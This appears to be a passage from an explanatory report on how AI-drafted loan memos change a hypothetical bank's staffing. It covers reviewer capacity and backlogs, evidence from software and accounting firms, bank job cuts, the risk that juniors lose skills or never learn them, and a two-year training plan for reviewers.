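| Review per memo | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Escalations, at 2 hours each | None | 10% of memos | 10% of memos |
| Total hours | 26,000 | 3,800 | 11,600 |
| Staff who draft or prepare | 200 | 8 | 17 |
| Staff who review or handle escalations | 17 | 23 | 80 |
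| **Total staff** | **217** | **32** | **97** |

The staff numbers are rounded, which is why 8 and 23 add up to 32 instead of 31. Preparation means collecting the borrower's documents and sorting out the ones the input check rejects. The table has no escalations before AI, on the assumption that analysts settled the difficult points while writing.

With AI, the bank needs 185 fewer people in total but six more reviewers. If volume then doubles and each review takes an hour, the bank still needs less than half its original staff, but nearly five times its original number of reviewers. Review grows from 8% of the work to 74% with AI, and to 83% with the higher volume and hour-long reviews.

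Only a large increase in review time or volume would reverse the fall in total staff. At 4,000 memos a month, the bank would need 217 people again only if each review took about six hours. If reviews stayed at half an hour, volume would have to rise almost sevenfold, to about 27,400 memos a month. The number of checkers is much more sensitive to review time, since every extra ten minutes per memo requires between five and six more people.

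The table also leaves out the time needed to check the reviewers' work. Reviewing 100 seeded memos takes 50 hours a month. If a separate team also re-examined 300 approved memos at an hour each, the bank would need about three more people.

### Testing the four assumptions

The number of memos is likely to rise because each one costs less to produce. At $80 an hour, the rate implied by the bank's $40 half-hour review, a memo used to cost $520 in working time and now costs $76. It is therefore now worth writing a memo for a small loan that earns the bank $300. Many of the additional memos would be for loans where an error costs little, so the bank might review only a sample of them, but it would still need people to do that.

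Review time could increase or decrease. Reviewers of an AI-written memo have to work out from the file why sales should grow by 20%, because they can't ask a human author. Source links and automatic recalculation save time. If they cut the average review to 20 minutes, the bank would need about 18 people to review and handle escalations, almost the same number as before AI.

More errors mean more corrections and more escalations. If the share of memos that reviewers escalate rose from 10% to 20%, the bank would need nearly seven more people to handle escalations, and they would have to be among its most experienced.

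The assumption most likely to be wrong is that drafters did no checking. An analyst who spends six hours with the bakery's accounts may notice that one tax return belongs to the owner's café, or call the owner and hear about the rival that closed. The bank's records don't list this work as checking. If it took up one of the six hours, replacing it would require 4,000 hours a month, or 33 people, more than the 32 the bank planned to keep. People may not need to do all of it, because a program can compare the tax numbers on the returns. But before the bank cuts the jobs, it should have someone watch a few analysts at work and write down what they check.

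### Queues and peaks

Staffing for the average workload is not enough in practice, because work doesn't arrive evenly. Even the rounding in the table matters, because the bank needs 23.3 people to review and handle escalations, and with only 23 it would fall another 40 hours behind every month.

A review team with little spare capacity can take months to recover from a peak. Seventeen reviewers can handle 4,080 memos a month, which is enough when 4,000 arrive. If 5,000 arrive in March, 920 remain at the end of the month. From April the team can review only 80 more memos a month than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes almost a year. With 20 reviewers, only 200 memos would remain, and the team would clear them in about a week. The three extra reviewers cost roughly $29,000 a month and appear idle for much of the year, so managers looking for savings are likely to consider cutting them.

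Small specialist teams need more slack than large ones. Suppose only one person can handle escalated restaurant loans. Each takes two hours on average, and the work fills 90% of that person's time. If cases arrive at random and vary a lot in length, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of 18 working hours before the specialist opens the file. If seven people could each take any escalated case and were equally busy, the average wait would be about two hours.

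A backlog can also lower the quality of review. US lenders have a 30-day deadline, so the bank can't leave memos in the queue indefinitely. The easiest response is to raise everyone's daily quota temporarily, but reviewers then catch fewer errors in the months when the most errors arrive. It would be safer to bring in former drafters for a few weeks or give well-secured renewals a lighter check.

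### A software company that doubled its output

The best measurements of what happens to reviewers when AI increases the amount of work to review come from software development, where programmers normally read each other's changes before adding them to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes).

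The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
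| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more changes after the target, even though these percentages fell. For every 100 changes before the target, the company later had about 310. People commented on roughly 65 of these, up from 39. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Careful review therefore grew at about the same pace as the number of reviewers. The rest of the growth was in changes that people approved without comment and changes that no person reviewed, which rose from 11 of the original 100 to about 99 of the 310.

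The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is the strongest argument that the company lost little by reviewing less. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. The number of reversals still grew, because the total number of changes was much larger. Reversals also include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. An equivalent measure would reassure a lender even less, because a bad loan may take two years to fail, while a faulty program can fail within hours.

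AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author. Much of this may be waiting time. If reviews at the invented bank took 20% more working time, the bank would need three or four more reviewers.

This evidence comes from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, where developers chose when to start using AI. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.1, and they consider the company close to a best case. Reviewers elsewhere may therefore face less pressure, because output grows less.

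Reviewers' attention has declined in other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or work with it. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many review comments per 1,000 lines of AI-assisted code as they had written in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. For changes without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Overloaded reviewers would explain both declines. If AI-assisted code needed fewer comments, that would explain only the first, although some of the second group's changes probably involved AI that went undetected.

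AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the work of human reviewers. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, their maintainers went through about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Contributors sent in more changes at first, and automated accounts sent in more and larger ones. The tool's own comments also gave maintainers more to read. A bank that adds an AI checker should allow time for people to review the checker's flags before it cuts any reviewers.

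### When volume exceeds review capacity

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that any review process can be genuine only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the reviewers' total available time. Above that limit, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less attention, and if the overload continues, review becomes nominal. As evidence, Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and more of those patents turn out to be invalid.

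Suppose the invented bank's volume doubles to 8,000 memos but it keeps its 17 reviewers. They now have 15 minutes for each memo. Under Lijo's search model, they catch about 45% of errors instead of 70%.

| | 4,000 memos, 30 minutes each | 8,000 memos, 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Material errors | 200 | 400 |
| Caught | 140 | 180 |
| Missed | 60 | 220 |

The number of missed errors nearly quadruples, but the bank's managers see only that reviewers caught 180 errors instead of 140, which looks like better work. Naito makes the general point that an institution responds to the errors it observes, which are the ones its reviewers caught.

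Naito argues that hiring more reviewers only delays a shortage. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed number of people, the workload eventually exceeds capacity whatever the starting point. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity postpones this by 2.6 years. Naito prefers to slow the growth of the workload, for instance by limiting how many items each person may submit.

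For a team that is already near capacity, however, adding reviewers helps more than slowing the growth in workload. Suppose the invented bank has 20 reviewers, needs 17, and its workload grows by 30% a year. It runs out of capacity in about eight months. Halving the growth rate gives it about seven more months, while doubling the number of reviewers gives it more than two and a half more years. Slowing growth is the better remedy only when the team starts with plenty of spare capacity.

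The assumption that hiring can't keep pace is also weaker for a bank than for a patent office or a scientific journal. Reviewing an ordinary memo gains the bank more than it costs, so the bank can afford another reviewer for every additional 240 memos a month. If the number of reviewers grows by 30% a year along with the number of memos, the bank never reaches the limit. But it may not find enough people who can recognise a bad growth forecast.

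Naito restricts the argument to fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical check can settle whether an output is correct, a person or firm is accountable, and anyone can submit as much as they like. Japan's patent office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The argument doesn't cover institutions that control their own caseload, such as a hospital using AI for diagnosis. A bank is somewhere in between because it can't stop businesses from using AI to apply to ten lenders at once, but it can tighten its lending criteria, stop advertising, or limit its assistant to drafting as many memos a day as its reviewers can read.

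When there are more memos than reviewers can handle, review becomes nominal if the bank insists on a signature for every memo. The bank could instead review half of the 8,000 memos properly and record openly that nobody reviewed the rest. If it chose that half at random, it would miss 260 errors, more than the 220 it misses by hurrying through all the memos. If it could identify a half that contained 83% of the errors, it would miss only about 168. Reviewing half properly is therefore better than hurrying through them all only if the bank has a good way of choosing which memos to skip.

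Using AI to check AI outputs for traceable errors can free up reviewer capacity, because testing the checker on a few hundred memos with planted errors takes far less time than reading thousands of real ones. Naito dismisses AI checking because someone would then have to verify the checker. That objection is stronger for judgment errors, where the checker and the reviewer may overlook the same things.

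### Job cuts, hiring freezes and actual headcounts

Job-cut announcements are poor evidence about reviewers because banks rarely say how many of the jobs involve checking. If the invented bank went from 217 people to 32, the headline would be 185 lost jobs, with no mention of the six extra checkers it had hired. Announcements also describe what companies intend to do, and companies have their own reasons for mentioning AI.

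Barclays announced in October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its worldwide workforce, by the end of the year (Euronews, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI to improve efficiency*, 2026). It had already made 1,000 of the cuts (Cameron, *AI is coming for bankers*, 2026). Executives said that 60% of the cuts would affect support functions and mentioned needing fewer software developers. The reduced need for developers fits the staffing example, since developers mostly produce work rather than check it. However, He and colleagues' findings suggest that the remaining developers will have more to review.

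It isn't clear how many of these jobs AI replaced. Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because the bank was also cutting costs and modernising its technology. The trade union Unite called AI an "excuse" for the cuts.

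In May 2026, Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15% of its back-office roles by 2030. It had 52,271 of these roles at the end of 2025, so Retail Banker International puts the reduction at over 7,800. The functions affected include risk management and regulatory compliance, which form the second line of defence, but the bank hasn't said how many of the cuts will come from these two functions. It could cut many compliance jobs without weakening its controls if AI takes over the routine reports that compliance staff write. But it will have fewer people to check more work if it cuts those who question the lending teams' models while those teams use more AI.

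*From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) reports that Bill Winters, the chief executive, described the plan as replacing "lower-value human capital" in some cases and later apologised for upsetting colleagues. The head of another large bank told journalists that same day that AI was having no material effect on jobs. Forecasts also vary widely. Morgan Stanley estimated in late 2025 that over 200,000 European banking jobs could be at risk within five years, and by June 2026 it had doubled its forecast of AI-related job losses. Because the forecast changed so much in about half a year, it is a weak basis for deciding how many reviewers to keep.

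Headcounts have so far changed much less than forecast. Fortune (2025) compared staff numbers at large US banks in September 2025 with those in 2024. Bank of America had four fewer employees. JPMorgan had 2,000 more, over a third of them in corporate operations, and Goldman Sachs had about 1,800 more despite several rounds of layoffs. Experts told the magazine that banks were using AI to put off hiring. These figures predate the 2026 announcements, so they show only that the change started slowly.

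Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that by July 2026, banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. A freeze reduces staff without an announcement, and it does so unevenly because the losses depend on who resigns. If a tenth of the invented bank's employees leave each year and it replaces none of them, it could lose three of its seven escalation specialists while still having more drafters than it needs.

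Kristin Milchanowski, chief AI and data officer at the Canadian bank BMO, called AI-related layoffs "lazy" (Crosman, 2026, *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs*). Tania Babina, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, said there was no systematic evidence that AI was taking jobs (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*). The companies that deploy AI most are generally also recruiting more people (Crosman, 2026, *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too*). This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, because a growing company has both more money for AI and more reason to hire. In Fortune (2026), by contrast, most executives agreed that AI would lead to job cuts.

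At least one bank has reversed cuts it attributed to AI. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said that a voice bot answering customers' calls had made 45 jobs redundant. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees stay. The case was small and involved no loan review jobs, but the bank made a mistake that the staffing formula can help prevent. It counted the hours the bot would save and misjudged the volume of work that remained.

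### Auditors and accountants

Auditing is closer to loan review than software or call-centre work is, because auditors also check figures. Anastassia Fedyk, James Hodson, Natalya Khimich and Tatiana Fedyk published the best-known study of AI and audit staffing, *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, in 2022. They used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how much the 36 largest US audit firms had invested in AI specialists, then compared firms that invested more with those that invested less.

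Audit firms that invested one standard deviation more in AI (a typical difference between firms) had 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. Their clients were also 5% less likely to have to correct their audited accounts later. If AI caused both, it let firms employ fewer people without making their checks worse. But firms chose how much to invest, and better-run firms may have invested more. The AI of that period also mostly flagged unusual transactions for auditors to examine and gave them no extra drafts to read, so the finding is weak evidence about a bank whose AI writes 4,000 memos a month.

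*Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, surveyed 277 accountants and found that those who used generative AI served 55% more clients a week. They also spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry and more on tasks such as talking to clients and quality assurance. The accountants reported these figures themselves, and productive accountants may have been quicker to adopt AI. If AI does let the average accountant serve 55% more clients, a firm needs about a third fewer accountants for the same clients, or the same number if it finds enough new clients.

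## What reviewers need to know, and how they learn it

The staffing formula doesn't account for differences in what reviewers know. An employee who can trace a cash flow to a tax return may not be able to judge whether a bakery can grow by 20%. Reviewers need three kinds of knowledge to find the errors in a loan memo, and they also need the authority to get those errors corrected.

*Knowledge of the field* means knowing what is normal for a type of business or loan. A credit officer who has it asks who the bakery's largest customers are, even if the memo doesn't mention them. *Knowledge of the customer* means knowing facts about one borrower or deal, such as the closure of the bakery's rival. A reviewer with *knowledge of how the AI fails* knows where to look first. The invented bank's assistant sometimes takes a real number from the wrong line, projects last year's growth forward, or repeats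 a loan officer's opinion as if it were analysis. This knowledge goes out of date fastest, because a vendor's update can replace familiar errors with new ones.

Few employees have all three kinds of knowledge as well as the authority to change the memo, so the bank can divide the review among several people.

| Part of the bakery's memo | Class of error | Who can review it | What that person needs |
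|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from the accounts | Traceable | Trained clerk | Basic bookkeeping, and a list of the lines the AI confuses |
| Loan terms and guarantees | Traceable | Trained clerk, or a lawyer for unusual clauses | Access to the whole file |
| Growth forecast | Judgment | Experienced credit officer | Knowledge of the trade, and the loan officer's notes on the bakery |
| Risks the memo leaves out | Judgment | Experienced credit officer | Knowledge of how similar businesses have failed |
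| Value of the building | Judgment | Property valuer | Local prices |
| Interest rates by neighbourhood | Pattern | Data specialist | Several hundred memos, statistics and lending law |
| Final amount and terms | Judgment | Credit manager | Authority for the amount |

Other financial work divides in a similar way. In a car insurance claim, a clerk can match the garage's invoice to the amount claimed, but it may take an engineer to judge whether the accident could have caused the damage. In a company's accounts, a bookkeeper can match a payment to a builder's invoice, but an accountant has to decide whether the new shopfront is a repair or an asset.

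A clerk who finds an invented guarantee in a memo can delete it. If the clerk thinks the growth forecast looks odd, they probably can't prove it's wrong and have no authority to change it, but they can still escalate the memo.

### When checking is easier than producing

A bank would save money if junior staff could check everything the AI writes. People usually argue that junior staff can do this because recognising a right answer takes less skill than finding it. Anyone can tell whether a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut the key. The argument works if the reviewer can run a test that settles whether the output is right, instead of redoing the work.

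Such a test exists for a figure with a page reference. Finding the bakery's cash flow in a long file may require some accounting knowledge, but comparing the memo's number with the cited line mostly requires care. The clerk also has to confirm that the page is for the right business and year, which a short checklist can cover.

No such test exists for an omission. To notice that the memo ignores the café chain that buys 60% of the bread, a reviewer has to work out which risks matter for a bakery, which is much of the work of writing the memo. A plausible but wrong forecast is similarly hard to catch, because the reviewer needs an independent expectation of the bakery's growth to compare with the 20%.

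Ignoring this difference can be expensive. Suppose half of the bank's 200 monthly errors are traceable and half are judgment errors. Experienced reviewers catch 90 of the traceable errors and 50 of the judgment errors, which gives the bank's detection rate of 70%. Clerks also catch 90 traceable errors but only 15 judgment errors. If clerks cost $40 an hour and experienced reviewers cost $80, using clerks for every review saves the bank $80,000 a month but misses 35 more errors, which cost $175,000.

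Splitting the review between clerks and credit officers works better. If clerks spend 10 minutes on the figures and credit officers spend 20 minutes on the rest, the monthly cost falls from $160,000 to about $133,000. The bank catches as many errors as before, as long as credit officers can judge a business without tracing its figures themselves. Some probably can't, because they notice problems by working through the accounts.

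As AI improves, a larger share of its errors may be ones that clerks can't catch. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), an October test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, sorted the causes of wrong results. Among the strongest agents, from Anthropic and OpenAI, 85% of the faulty attempts came from misreading or poor professional judgment and only 13% from errors in building or delivering the model. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The 85% overstates the need for experts, because a clerk can catch some misreadings by checking the source. In one faulty workbook, the share of customers using a product kept growing past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large. A junior employee who knows that a share can't exceed 100% could have found that error without knowing the market.

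People don't seem to feel that checking hard work is easier than doing it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants three times. In the last round, their average confidence was 63.6% for solving complex problems on their own and 59.1% for verifying AI's answers to such problems. People can misjudge their own ability, but these self-reports don't support the idea that anyone can check complex work.

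### What experience adds

The most relevant evidence on experience comes from bookkeeping, where Choi and Xie surveyed accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms' software can suggest a category for a transaction and give a confidence score. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants tended to step in when confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions that the software had flagged as uncertain. Choi and Xie add that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of the AI's suggestions. Inexperienced accountants can therefore both accept bad suggestions and pass over good ones, as one would expect if they can't tell the two apart.

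Experience only partly protected accountants. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that when the AI suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction, accountants still tended to follow it.

The study also can't show that experience caused the difference. Senior accountants may intervene more because they have the authority to, or because they handle different clients. Nearly all the accountants in the survey used software from the company that supplied the data, as the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out. The firms also chose whether to adopt the AI. Partly to solve this last problem, Choi and Xie registered an experiment that assigns about 300 accountants to work either with or without AI.

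A senior title doesn't guarantee a good review. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 813 managers from finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with built-in errors. About half of the managers in the wider sample were directors or vice presidents. The average score was about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right. A manager who caught 40% of the errors and was right in 60% of the flags would get this score, so it isn't a detection rate. The managers also had very little time, only four minutes per document if they reviewed all five. No novices took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

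In one group of managers, 98% requested a further review when it cost them nothing, but 45% did when they lost money for requesting it unnecessarily. If the invented bank lets reviewers escalate freely, its few specialists may receive far more than 10% of memos. The bank could limit this without penalizing reviewers for being unsure by asking them to name the part of the memo that worries them.

Wiles and colleagues mainly tested whether the AI's label matters. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents and others that "ALEX-3", an AI employee, had drafted them. Across all managers, the label made no clear difference. But among those whose organisations already list AI agents on organisational charts, the employee label lowered the review score by about 16%, and managers assigned less of the responsibility to themselves. This subgroup effect is weaker evidence than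 an effect in the whole sample would be. Still, it supports the Financial Stability Board's decision to drop the phrase "synthetic employees", and a bank loses nothing by calling its assistant a tool.

### A year inside an accounting firm

Surveys and short experiments don't show how professional judgment changes in daily work. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) commissioned a year-long study of this at Beever and Struthers, a mid-sized British accounting firm that is now part of Menzies. According to ICAS (2026), researchers from two business schools surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals, held 50 in-depth interviews, ran skills-development activities and wrote four case studies. Herman (2026), in *AI in accountancy How to mitigate the risks*, writes that the researchers also followed four people for six months to see how they used AI.

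The case studies covered corporate finance research, benchmarking for internal audit, extracting information from the UK company register, and planning an audit by reviewing a client's board minutes. The project's site, *Generative AI in Accounting and Auditing*, warns that summaries can lose context. For example, an auditor who reads 200 pages of minutes may notice that the directors twice postponed a discussion of a lawsuit. An AI summary may list the decisions but omit the postponements, and a reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to ask about the lawsuit.

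*Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement* (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the project, used fieldwork and 22 interviews to identify three ways in which ChatGPT affected accountants' judgment. Accountants used it as a sparring partner to test their reasoning, they asked it for feedback, and it began to encroach on judgments they used to make themselves. Using it as a sparring partner is the most promising of these because the accountant starts with an opinion. A credit officer could likewise write down a view of the bakery's growth and ask the AI for the best arguments against it.

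The effect on feedback matters most for training. Junior staff drove the adoption of ChatGPT at the firm, while senior staff often considered it a risk. A junior who asks ChatGPT whether a draft is good enough gets an answer in seconds, but the senior never learns what the junior misunderstood. In *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, Chai, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) warn that such "AI loops" could replace feedback between people and widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced staff. They also raise the possibility of "never skilling", in which people never acquire a skill at all.

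In the survey, 74% of respondents said that generative AI sped up their tasks, but only 22% said that it had substantially increased their overall work rate. Checking may use up some of the time saved, although the survey doesn't establish this. The survey also found that 72% worried that the AI could produce errors or incorrect decisions. This suggests that the accountants knew they had to check its work, but it doesn't indicate whether they were able to.

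The study is strong because the researchers watched real work over months, but it covers only one firm, and people from Menzies took part in the project. The published findings describe how accountants worked and what they thought, but don't include how many errors they caught with and without AI. The study is therefore good evidence that the way juniors learn is changing, but not of how much worse their judgment will be.

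### Who will replace today's reviewers

The bank's current reviewers learned to judge memos by writing them. Someone who has forecast the sales of 100 small shops, and later seen what happened to some of them, has an idea of how often one good year is followed by another. Before the bank used AI, it had 200 people writing memos and 17 reviewing them. If a tenth of the reviewers left each year, the bank had to promote only one or two writers to replace them.

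With AI, the bank needs two or three replacements a year for its 23 reviewers and escalation specialists, but only eight junior employees remain. They collect documents, which teaches them little about credit. If the number of memos doubled and each review took an hour, the bank would need eight replacements a year from a group of 17 junior employees.

For several years, the bank could rehire writers it had let go, so managers might not notice the shortage until those people had retired or changed careers. Each bank also has a reason to let its rivals do the training, because a reviewer can leave for a competitor right after being trained, but if every bank does this, none will find reviewers to hire.

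In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026), Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor and former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes entry-level jobs as apprenticeships in disguise. He says AI has cut "the subsidy". At the invented bank, the subsidy was the value of the memos junior analysts wrote while they learned, which meant the bank never had to budget for their learning separately. Now the AI produces the same memo for much less, and every hour a junior spends writing one is a visible training cost.

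Data on junior hiring point in the same direction, but they cover many occupations. Using US payroll records, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Accountants Daily's *The silent cost of AI efficiency* notes that the effect was muted where AI helped workers instead of replacing them. The economists caution that AI may not explain all of the pattern, according to ifa's *How AI may create a new accounting generation gap*. A Harvard working paper based on data about 62 million workers similarly suggests that companies that adopt generative AI hire fewer juniors, with much less effect on existing senior employees, according to Estrada (2026), in *AI is rewriting the entry-level finance job*.

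The evidence from finance itself is mostly opinion. James Tucker, who leads corporate finance and strategy at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), told Estrada that entry-level hiring had not totally stopped. He expects finance departments to hire fewer people, choose them for judgment, and have them control the quality of AI outputs. But AI is taking over the work through which juniors used to develop that judgment. *Wealth management has got junior advisors' first 90 days covered* (Williams, 2026) reports that wealth managers face the same difficulty with new advisers.

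### Lost skills and skills never learned

Experienced reviewers could also get worse if they stop practising. The best-known measurement of this comes from medicine. Before their clinics introduced an AI aid, experienced doctors at several centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without the aid.

The drop of 6 percentage points may not reflect a loss of skill, for reasons listed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds, only 19 doctors took part, and neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly. A doctor who had lost the skill should have done worse on those measures too. The study justifies looking for the same effect among credit officers, but it isn't good evidence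 that they will suffer it.

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning is stronger, because some of it comes from randomised experiments. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several. After brief help from AI with mathematics or reading, people gave up sooner and performed worse on their own. Programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, in a study that *Brainrot* (2026) reports had 52 participants. Another experiment found that people benefited from AI while they had it, but their skill was unchanged afterwards. An OECD review cited in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) similarly describes several studies in which people performed better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes performed worse, once they lost access.

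How people use AI probably matters more for their learning than whether they use it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers removed it. People who are bad at puzzles may ask for more help, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that asking for help harms learning. But in a statistical model that estimated each person's ability, learning was more closely linked to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. The experiment was short and the AI was simulated, so the result may not hold for skills that take years to learn.

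The two problems also have different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill through disuse, and says it is in principle the easiest problem to fix, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. Deskilling is also easier to detect, because earlier results show what the person could once do. A trainee who never learned to judge a forecast has no earlier results, so the bank can discover the problem only by comparing the trainee with experienced colleagues.

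### What banks and consultants proposed in 2026

Several proposals have juniors do the work themselves before they see the AI's version. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports that the oil company Shell now requires juniors to frame the problem, test assumptions and produce a baseline analysis before they use AI to refine it. It also reports better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no figures. The logic-puzzle experiment offers some support for the approach.

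Goel and colleagues at BCG also describe an Indian bank that holds sessions without AI on the first Friday of every month. Other companies run AI failure drills, in which trainers add invented facts and unexpected answers to training modules to see how employees react. One Friday a month is probably too little to teach someone credit analysis, though it may help people who already know it.

Tucker would give the remaining manual work to fewer people. He estimates that about 10% of account reconciliations are hard to automate. If a large group of juniors shared these, each would get too little practice. At the invented bank, the equivalent is the 400 memos a month that reviewers escalate. If six trainees divided these and sat in on the decisions, each would see more than 60 difficult cases a month. Tucker also recommends rotating juniors between finance and the rest of the business, because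 he finds them strong on technique but weak on how businesses work.

Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, wants companies to combine apprenticeships with AI models (Crosman, 2026, *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?*). Accounting firms are adding controls as well as training. A partner at one firm told ICAEW that some very junior staff may use AI without checking its work, and that the firm had introduced safeguards. Accountants Daily's *When the draft becomes the truth* recommends that staff attach their prompts, their sources and their reasons for accepting or rejecting the main points of an AI draft. A senior can then see where a junior's reasoning went wrong, which they couldn't see from a finished memo.

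Few companies have gone beyond proposals. When BCG asked 70 senior leaders about deskilling, half said they already saw it in their organisations and 53% mentioned slower development of junior staff, but only one in ten companies had a strategy or targeted measures against deskilling. These are the impressions of a small group, collected by a firm that sells advice on the subject. In a separate survey of workers, BCG (2026) found that 72% thought expectations about skills had shifted and 36% felt sufficiently trained.

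### Comparing the training methods

The table gives the cost for one learner at the bank's rate of $80 an hour.

| Method | Time and cost | What it teaches best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a memo without AI | 6 hours, $480 | Knowledge of the field | Experiments in other fields, mostly short |
| Discussing past loans that failed | 2 hours, $160, plus preparation | Knowledge of the field | Mainly reasoning |
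| Reviewing a seeded error, with feedback | 30 minutes, $40, plus writing the error | How the AI fails | The bank can measure it directly |
| Rotation to another team | 3 months, up to $28,800 | Knowledge of customers | Expert opinion and interviews |
| Paired review with a senior | 1 extra hour, $80 a memo | Judgment on real cases | Interviews and company examples |

Writing a memo takes a lot of time, so the bank should assign it to the staff who learn most from it. A trainee who has never forecast a shop's sales needs to practice this many times. An experienced officer can instead spend ten minutes recording a view before opening the AI's memo, which still involves some of the same reasoning.

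Past loan failures are inexpensive training material, but if a session uses only failed loans, trainees soon learn to predict failure and may then reject sound borrowers. The session should also include loans that borrowers repaid, and the trainer should reveal each outcome only after everyone has written down a decision.

Seeded errors, which the bank already uses to measure its detection rate, give the fastest feedback. Writing them by hand might take as long as finding them, but AI can help. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a method in which experts list errors they have seen in real financial documents and a language model inserts similar ones into suitable passages, such as paragraphs with more than three numbers for calculation errors. Someone still has to confirm that each change is really an error and would matter. Trainees may also improve only at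 finding the types of error on the list, so the bank should keep some types out of training and use them only for tests.

Rotation costs the most, though the $28,800 estimate is probably too high because it assumes that the learner does nothing useful for three months. It is also the best way to learn what customers don't put in their accounts. The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* reports that the ICAS study's researchers also regard client contact, on-site work and mentoring as vital to professional judgment.

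In a paired review, the trainee and the senior reviewer should first examine the memo separately. Otherwise, the trainee will probably wait for the senior reviewer's opinion and agree with it. The useful part is discussing their disagreements, so they can skip the discussion if they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

### A training plan for the invented bank

The bank needs two or three new reviewers a year. If a quarter of trainees drop out, it should hire three a year. Training takes two years, so the bank will have about six trainees at any time.

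| Months | Work | Training | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Checks documents and traces figures | Writes one memo a week from an old file without AI, then compares it with the AI's draft and the loan's outcome | Catches 90% of seeded traceable errors |
| 7–12 | Three months with loan officers, three with the team that handles troubled loans | Visits borrowers and writes up why loans failed | Explains five past loans to a panel, including some that borrowers repaid |
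| 13–18 | Reviews memos alongside a senior | Records a view first, then discusses differences | Senior rarely finds a serious error the trainee missed |
| 19–24 | Reviews small renewals alone | Gets feedback on seeded errors within two days | Catches about half of seeded judgment errors, as experienced reviewers do |

Even on a test with 50 seeded judgment errors, a trainee who catches half could have a true catch rate anywhere from 37% to 63%. The bank should therefore combine the last test with the senior's assessment and give trainees near the limit a few more months.

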